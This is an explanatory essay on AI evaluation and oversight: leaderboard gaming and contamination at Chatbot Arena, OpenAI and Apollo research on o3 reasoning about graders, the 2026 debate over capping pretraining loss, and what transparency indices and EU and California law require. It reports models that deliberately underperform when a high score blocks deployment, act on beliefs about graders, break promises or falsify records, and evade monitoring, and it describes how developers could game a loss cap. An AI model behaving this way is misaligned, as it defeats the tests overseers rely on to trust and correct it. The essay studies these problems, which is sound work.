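The rules still allow a developer to test many variants, and Arena still shares the results only with the developer. Neither has to publish how many variants were tested. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep developers happy. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it sells detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, which by June 2026 were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Anyone can check Arena's arithmetic with its public code and the data it releases, but outsiders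 cannot check the private tests.

### Three weaknesses of the tests themselves

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. Chatbot Arena's daily supply of new questions should reduce this risk but doesn't remove it, because visitors often submit questions that have been asked before. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

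A company with a large sample of one month's prompts could therefore prepare for part of the next month's test. The paper shows that companies had this opportunity, but not that any particular company used it. In July 2025 the site improved its filter for repeated prompts. The filter removes about 10% of votes but keeps a limited number of copies of each common prompt, so these prompts still count, though less than before.

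Epoch AI's page on Maverick shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to too easy. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, Maverick and an OpenAI model released the same month both scored 0%. The best score on the page is now 96%. MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, was useful in 2025, when Maverick scored 73%, but the best score is now 98%.

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, faults in the questions start to affect scores more than differences between models do. Suppose 2% of the official answers are wrong. A model that never made a mistake would score 98%. To score 100%, a model would have to reproduce the wrong answers, and the most likely explanation would be that it had seen them in training.

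A test has **poor construct validity** when it doesn't measure what its name suggests. One example is the Steerability score on the leaderboard Arena launched in June 2026 for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks for users. The score depended on whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it.

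Scoring models by the share of their mistakes they fix could favor a model that most users would like less. In an invented example, model X makes 40 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 36 of them when the user complains, while model Y makes 5 and fixes 4. X scores 90% and Y scores 80%, although X leaves four mistakes uncorrected and Y leaves only one.

Arena found the flaw because the newest models needed fewer corrections and the score didn't reflect this. On 30 September 2026 it changed the method to count every turn it could judge, and it explained the change publicly, which is more than most companies do for their internal tests. But anyone who used the old scores to choose the model that best follows instructions may have chosen badly, and more data would not have helped them.

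### Models that reason about the grader

Even a sound test can mislead if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is grading it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes how this reasoning grew during part of o3's reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's chain of thought mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests. The model never mentioned this in tests of ability, but over the same training it also came to reason more in those tests about how its work would be graded or checked.

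In one of the tests, researchers told the model that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above a certain threshold. The model mentioned being evaluated more often as training progressed in this version, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would stop deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may therefore understate what a model can do if the model has been given a reason to fail.

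Reading a model's chain of thought is an unreliable way to measure this, because the model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, measures behaviour instead. It defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model can exploit a faulty test out of habit, without thinking about the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour.

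To measure reward-seeking, the researchers changed what a model believed and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, which do the same job in more lines. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences, and both copies then wrote code.

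Setting the grader against another authority is the clever part. If the researchers had taught the model only that graders like comprehensions, it might have used more of them because it assumed users liked them too, or because the documents had put comprehensions in its mind. With opposite preferences, the model has to side with someone. The measure is:

$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

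Here $f$ is a feature, such as comprehensions, and $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses it rather than the opposite. $G_f$ means that the copy believes the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it believes the developer prefers the opposite. Some invented results show how to read the gap:

| Model (invented) | Uses comprehensions when the grader prefers them | Uses comprehensions when the developer prefers them | Grader gap |
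|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Follows the developer | 30% | 80% | −50 points |

The grader gap tended to grow over the course of o3's training, as measured in copies saved at different points, again before any safety training. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as the user against the developer, the gaps stayed small. So the model was becoming more responsive to graders in particular, not simply more obedient to everyone.

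Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. Some copies believed that graders reward finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others believed the reverse. The belief made little difference to whether the model kept its promise early in training, but a large difference late in training. A second test, about falsifying records for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

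The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew. gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions, while a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had a gap of 86. The gap moved much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's view that this model had absorbed the hacking less deeply. These checks make it more believable that the gap measures something real. They don't show how a released model behaves, because the o3 copies had no safety training and had learned exactly what graders want from the invented documents.

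The results still weaken the case for treating a good score on an honesty test as evidence that a model will be honest in use. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty. If such a model passes the test 90% of the time, and a model that is honest for better reasons passes 95% of the time, the overseer should still put the chance at about 19% after a pass. The pass provides almost no information about whether the model's honesty depends on expecting a reward, even if the test's questions are fair and its score is accurate.

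OpenAI ran into this problem with o3. Between the end of capability training and release, the rate of dishonest or otherwise bad behaviour in the test about falsifying records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the rate of reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader.

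### Better ways to test

Hidden test sets, the usual remedy for contamination, work only while they stay hidden. A developer that runs its own model receives the questions as soon as anyone tests the model, just as companies receive Arena's prompts. The tester therefore needs either a private copy of the model or an enforceable promise that the developer will delete the questions. Hiding the questions also doesn't fix a score like Steerability, which measured the wrong thing.

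Independent test runs help most when a company has tested one model and released another. HELM ran its own tests, and Arena added the released Maverick to its leaderboard within a week of Meta's announcement. A new run also removes the luck from a score that was the best of many, but not the effects of training for the test, because those are part of the released model.

Singh and colleagues wanted a stronger rule that would require Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and limit each company to a small number of variants at a time, perhaps three. Companies would dislike publishing results for models they had abandoned, and some might stop testing in public. A weaker rule would give readers most of the benefit. Arena could publish the number of variants, the votes for each and the spread of their scores, without naming the variants. Readers could then estimate how much of the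 winner's lead came from luck and how much came from choosing the variant that voters liked.

None of this would expose a reward-seeking model, because it can recognise even an independent test with hidden questions as a test. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training, in saved copies of the model, which only the developer can easily do. Behaviour can also be measured in real work. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims of success in sessions where people use agents for their own tasks.

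Developers could also give a model the same kind of task in a recognisable test and in ordinary traffic, and record how often it misbehaves in each. A large difference would mean that the test score is a poor predictor of behaviour in use. For most products, only the developer has the traffic needed for this comparison.

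## The 2026 proposal to set limits by pretraining loss

A developer can test a model before reinforcement learning begins, when it has been trained to predict text but not yet to earn a reward. Companies have long done this in private to track their progress. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published some of his company's results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers use the same measure, pretraining loss, to agree on limits. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's results too, but listed three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. All three relate to the reward, because much of what the measure misses happens in reinforcement learning.

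### Loss and perplexity

To measure pretraining loss, the developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and splits it into tokens. At each point, the model uses the text so far to give a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

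Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is token number $t$, and $p$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Their product is 0.1, so the total loss is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.30, and the loss per token is 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

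Loss also measures compression, since a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. At a loss of 0.99, 1,000 tokens take up about 1,430 bits, compared with about 1,100 at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a good compressor, and that most other methods only make use of it.

### The case for a limit

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 onwards, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the geometric average probability the model gave the correct token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

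| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small differences in loss become large differences in probability over many tokens. Over 100 tokens of code, a model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.99 does.

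Pachocki's best argument is that a limit on loss could hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test for. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which he writes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. He doesn't know what will appear around a loss of 0.70, and he expects current methods of auditing models to work less well by then. He also thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

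Loss has practical advantages too. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss would also reflect a more efficient way of pretraining, which a limit on computing power, the obvious alternative, would miss. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train.

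Pachocki therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

He conceded four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scores are hard to compare between companies. They aren't tied to evaluations that anyone could act on, so a regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They leave out progress made after pretraining. And because some text is impossible to predict, there is a limit to how low the loss can go, but nobody knows what it is.

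### GPT-4.5 and o3

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. His figures, as set out in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, compare four OpenAI models by their loss and by their score on Anthropic's capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
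|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Moving the limit doesn't help, because any limit that rules out o3 also rules out GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

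Outsiders can't recalculate the index, because Anthropic adapted it from Epoch AI's and added benchmarks that are mostly internal. Its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on how developers measure progress, though its score for o1 falls between the two that Epoch AI has published. A different mix of tests might narrow the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5, since reasoning models do especially well at mathematics and code, but it probably wouldn't remove the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

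OpenAI's curve also supports Kaplan. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but done little to slow the reasoning models that mattered more. Loss has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3, so a limit adopted now would restrict developers much more. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

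The only numerical estimate of how much a cap would slow progress comes from open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on Epoch AI's public index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the pace, from Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year to about 7.

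Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, particularly if a cap left later training as the main way to improve models. Companies would then put more effort into later training, and the slowdown might be smaller. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, and such a system could then build smarter ones despite the cap.

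Caputo had already warned early in 2025, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress comes from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Kaplan's figures are a strong case against using loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose that, and his mention of "other measurements" leaves room for a remedy.

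### Getting a worse score on purpose

A cap on loss gives developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, whereas most benchmarks give them a reason to make it look better. Leaked test text would make a model look more advanced and bring it closer to the limit, so contamination would hurt the developer. Overseers would need to watch for scores that understate a model's ability.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change how it trains a model so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. This would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though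 the model could still be extremely capable.

An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a milder version of the trick could be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only 0.1% to some harmless feature that makes up one token in every hundred. The loss on those tokens is 6.9, which raises the average to 0.82. A short round of training could later remove the handicap.

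Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors could catch most such tricks by reading the training code and data and giving the model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure about choices with an innocent explanation, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once or including data that makes its predictions worse on the test text.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also calls perplexity easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be even easier to game, which seems right. A chatbot trained with reinforcement learning can fail a test deliberately, as o3 sometimes did. A model that has only been pretrained has had much less opportunity to learn this, so the company would have to do the cheating itself, which might leave traces in code that an auditor can read.

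### More reinforcement learning

The third objection is the most serious because it implies that a cap could do harm even if everyone complied honestly. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan wrote "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which AI systems did things people didn't intend.

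A model trained harder against a faulty grader learns the fault more thoroughly, as happened with the goblins and the flattering GPT-4o. It may also learn other bad behavior. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a blog post on Kaplan's reply, cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

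A cap would also leave companies free to look for better pretraining methods and save them for later, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Someone could steal the unused methods, or a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would like the agreement to restrict this research too, but they favour a cap even without that restriction, because they think a temporary delay has some value and later versions could cover reinforcement learning. This addresses the complaint that a cap is incomplete, but it is a weaker response to Kaplan, since a company might shift its training towards the riskier stage years before the rules covered it.

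Kaplan wants to keep using pretraining loss and also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan for a waiting period after a company trains a much stronger model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

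These measures would have flagged o3, but they bring back the difficulties of testing a finished model. For example, a low score for evading monitors is reassuring only if the model tried to evade them. Using both loss and the later tests is worthwhile because they fail in different ways.

### Why one company's 0.77 is another's 1.00

A common limit also requires a common scale, which developers lack because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that difference of 0.23 is about the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

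The example is plausible. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the threshold. OpenAI staff replied that the figures are easy to adjust, and they are right about this part of the problem. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, which is 0.25 per character if the passage has 4,000 characters.

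The same problem can arise within one company. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens (an invented figure) and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the old scale. Part of the flat stretch in the curve would then be an artifact of the tokenizer change.

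Differences in test text are harder to correct for. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. If one company's code is more repetitive, any model will predict it better, and counting characters won't fix that. A good score on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee a good score on others. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures how well a model predicts 546 kinds of English text and code, so that nobody has to assume one kind represents the rest.

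In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan advised comparing the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. But the slopes also depend on the tokenizer. One that produces 1.3 times as many tokens divides every loss by 1.3, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 becomes a fall from 0.76 to 0.58. The percentage fall stays the same, so percentages are safer to compare than slopes.

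A shared test text would solve most of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put one together quite easily. The third party would then need to run each company's pretrained model on the text, or trust the company to do so.

### The missing account of the reward

If developers do adopt a limit on pretraining, overseers will need a matching account of reinforcement learning, because that is where a company under the limit would go to make progress. OpenAI's o3 shows what each document would contribute:

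| What an overseer has | What they could learn about o3 |
|---|---|
| Loss | It is almost level with GPT-4o |
| Loss and a capabilities index | It scores 22 points higher, and better pretraining explains very little of the gain |
| Both, and an account of the reward stage | Which environments and graders the gain came from, and whether any of them were faulty |

The account could be a Reward Report that groups environments by type of grader. It would also need to name the pretrained model, give its loss, and state the total amount of reinforcement learning. Companies treat that amount as a trade secret, but they could give auditors the exact figure and publish only how it compares with the previous model's.

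A limit could also have a second trigger, like the ones in a Reward Report. If a company's index score had risen by 10 points or more since the last review while its loss had hardly changed, the company would have to open the reward stage to auditors. This would direct auditors to models that a cap on loss lets through. On Kaplan's figures, the rule would have applied to o1, which scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. It would also have applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet if the last review had been of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, and some of the gain might come from giving a model more computing time per question.

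### What the companies have agreed

So far there is interest and some published data, but no agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. OpenAI staff have since said he wasn't making a specific proposal. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, backed the idea and suggested it could help with the safety standards companies had promised under a White House accord. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but describes the limits as commitments each company could adopt individually.

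Somebody would have to decide whether a model had crossed a limit, and later whether monitoring had improved enough to lift it. Larsen and colleagues support the cap only if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and they note that Pachocki doesn't name one. According to The Rupture Brief, the essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published eight days later doesn't name one either. Kaplan's post mentions independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might deter gaming. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have.

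Giving an auditor access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research, one of the things Kaplan wants to track. Anthropic gave METR deep access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A ruling that a model was above or below an agreed loss would reveal much less and might need few redactions, though an auditor's account of the reward stage would probably need many more.

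## What companies disclose and what the law requires

Anthropic could redact METR's evidence because companies mostly decide for themselves what the public learns about their models. The broadest survey of what they publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities has produced since 2023. The December edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main model. The average was about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

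### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each a question worth one point. They cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Seven companies answered the questions in their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports on the other six. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost 10 points.

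For the six companies without their own reports, the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude to search for disclosures. The agent found information the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on about 8. Even experts who search for weeks evidently overlook some of what a company has published.

| Company and model | Score | Share of the 12 points on acquiring data | Lists the abilities that it optimised after pretraining |
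|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 58% | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 17% | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 8% | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0% | No |
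| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0% | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | No |

One passage of the paper gives lower scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28), but only the scores in this table produce the stated average of 40.69. The last column comes from each company's score on the four capabilities indicators.

The top three companies sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they have more reason to ask questions. Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM, the top scorer, and with Google. The researchers disclose these partnerships and say they didn't affect the scores.

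### How much of the fall is real?

The 17-point drop greatly overstates how much the companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically optimised after pretraining. Four companies new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) also averaged only 21.5.

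Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points. Seven of them scored lower, but the changes ranged from a 37-point fall for Mistral to a 31-point rise for IBM. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that write their own reports often reveal facts they had never published, and in 2025 they scored about twice as high on average as companies whose reports were written by the researchers.

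Individual answers are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta described the stages of training and their objectives for an earlier model but not for Llama 4. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out that Meta also never published a technical report on Llama 4.

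The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### What companies said about rewards and tests

Six of the indicators are close to the two proposals that Casper and colleagues highlighted in 2023.

| What the company discloses | Companies that earned the point |
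|---|---|
| The objective of each stage of training | About half |
| The abilities it optimised after pretraining | 7 of 13 |
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 of 13 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 of 13 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the tests | 0 of 13 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 of 13 |

Companies publish scores much more readily than the information needed to interpret them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released results on capability tests without listing the abilities they had trained for. When a model scored well in mathematics, for example, readers could not tell whether its developer had rewarded it for mathematics. Nobody reported the overlap between training data and tests, so readers also could not tell how much of any score came from memory.

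The indicator on training objectives is easy to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which prints the scoring rules beside OpenAI's answers, shows that a company need only state the intent of each training stage. A company could earn the point without mentioning graders, weights or reward components. The sample entry for human feedback is "aligns model outputs with human preference judgments", which is true of almost any model trained this way.

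OpenAI did not earn the point for disclosing the stages of o3's training. It answered that it had scaled up reinforcement learning about tenfold, but did not list the stages or their objectives. Anthropic and Meta did not earn the point either. OpenAI also scored zero on the indicators about where its human-written data came from, what instructions the workers received, and how much they were paid. Casper and colleagues had asked for similar details in their 2023 list.

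IBM estimated that Granite cost $10 million to build, including $2 million for post-training and related experiments. This is one of the few figures disclosed about this stage of training. It shows an overseer how much of the work happened after pretraining, which OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, but it doesn't describe the reward.

The total score is a poor guide to what a company discloses about its reward, because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing the amount of water used in training adds as much to the score as disclosing the training objectives. DeepSeek published a formula for R1's reward but scored three points lower than OpenAI, which gave no objectives for o3. DeepSeek lost points on other indicators, such as those covering who uses its models and how it monitors them after release, where it disclosed nothing useful.

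Companies can also prepare for the index as they would for a benchmark. In 2025 the researchers supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the samples' format. Following them is legitimate, since they exist to show companies what to disclose, but a very high score partly reflects care in filling out the form.

A company earns a point in the index for disclosing something, whether or not it is true. Like a Reward Report, an answer can include a company's mistaken beliefs about its own training, such as Anthropic's belief that graders couldn't see Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning. The researchers check whether an answer is specific enough, but they don't have access to the records they would need to check whether it is right.

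### Annex XI of the EU AI Act

European law covers the reward more fully than the index does. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, this must include the training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Gilbert and colleagues had similarly wanted a Reward Report to state the goal and the developer's reasons for choosing it.

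If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must add "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". It must also describe any adversarial testing and how it adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

Annex XI therefore contains a loose form of both 2023 proposals. It doesn't mention the reward's components, weights or graders, so the developers of two models with very different rewards could both truthfully write that they optimised their model to predict text, then to produce replies that people prefer and answers that pass automatic checks. Developers may evaluate their models with public tests "or otherwise" with their own methods, so the results needn't be comparable between companies, as standard benchmarks were meant to make them. Many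 open models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which turns the first half of Annex XI into boxes to fill in.

Two of the form's boxes concern the reward. In one, the developer describes the main stages of training, the methods and design choices, and what the model is designed to optimise for, in a recommended 400 words. In the other, it explains how and why it made its key decisions about training, in about 200 words. A company with 1,000 training environments couldn't describe each of them in 400 words, but it could name each type of grader and say what share of training it covered. The form doesn't require companies to give this information.

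The form is more useful as a record of changes. Companies that sign the Code commit to keeping their documentation up to date and storing old versions for ten years. An official who obtained two versions could see, for example, that only the newer one lists user votes among the things a model was optimised for. This is a rough substitute for the changelog in a Reward Report, which would also explain what prompted the change.

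The public can't read the form. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers give the documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when it asks. National authorities can request it through the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model are entitled to a separate list of information, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which doesn't include what the model is designed to optimise for. A hospital that bought a chatbot built on another company's model would have no right under either list to know that the model had been rewarded for pleasing its users. The Code does encourage companies to consider publishing some of their documentation.

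The Code covers evaluations in a separate chapter on safety and security. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office a report with its test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. It also sends a specification of how it intends the model to behave. OpenAI could use its Model Spec for this. The samples are a good idea because an official can grade them again, but five is very few. If a judge had graded one reply in ten wrongly, five random replies would include no wrongly graded ones 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

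By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and five companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, had not signed any of it. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

Penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to Wan and colleagues. A developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines apply to supplying incorrect or misleading information as well as to supplying none, so the Act, unlike the index, gives companies a reason to be accurate. For models on the market before August 2025, which include every model the index scored, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

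The Act's most visible result so far is the public summary of training data, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. The Act may also have influenced Google, which added harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the Code, to its safety framework. But the form itself is private, so outsiders can't judge how well companies have described their rewards or know whether the AI Office has asked to see the descriptions.

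### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, takes nearly the opposite approach. It requires developers to publish more but has no requirements about the reward. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. The developer can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information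 it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to the public changelog that Gilbert and colleagues had in mind. But it covers the company's safety policy, not its reward, so a company can change every grader it uses without changing its framework.

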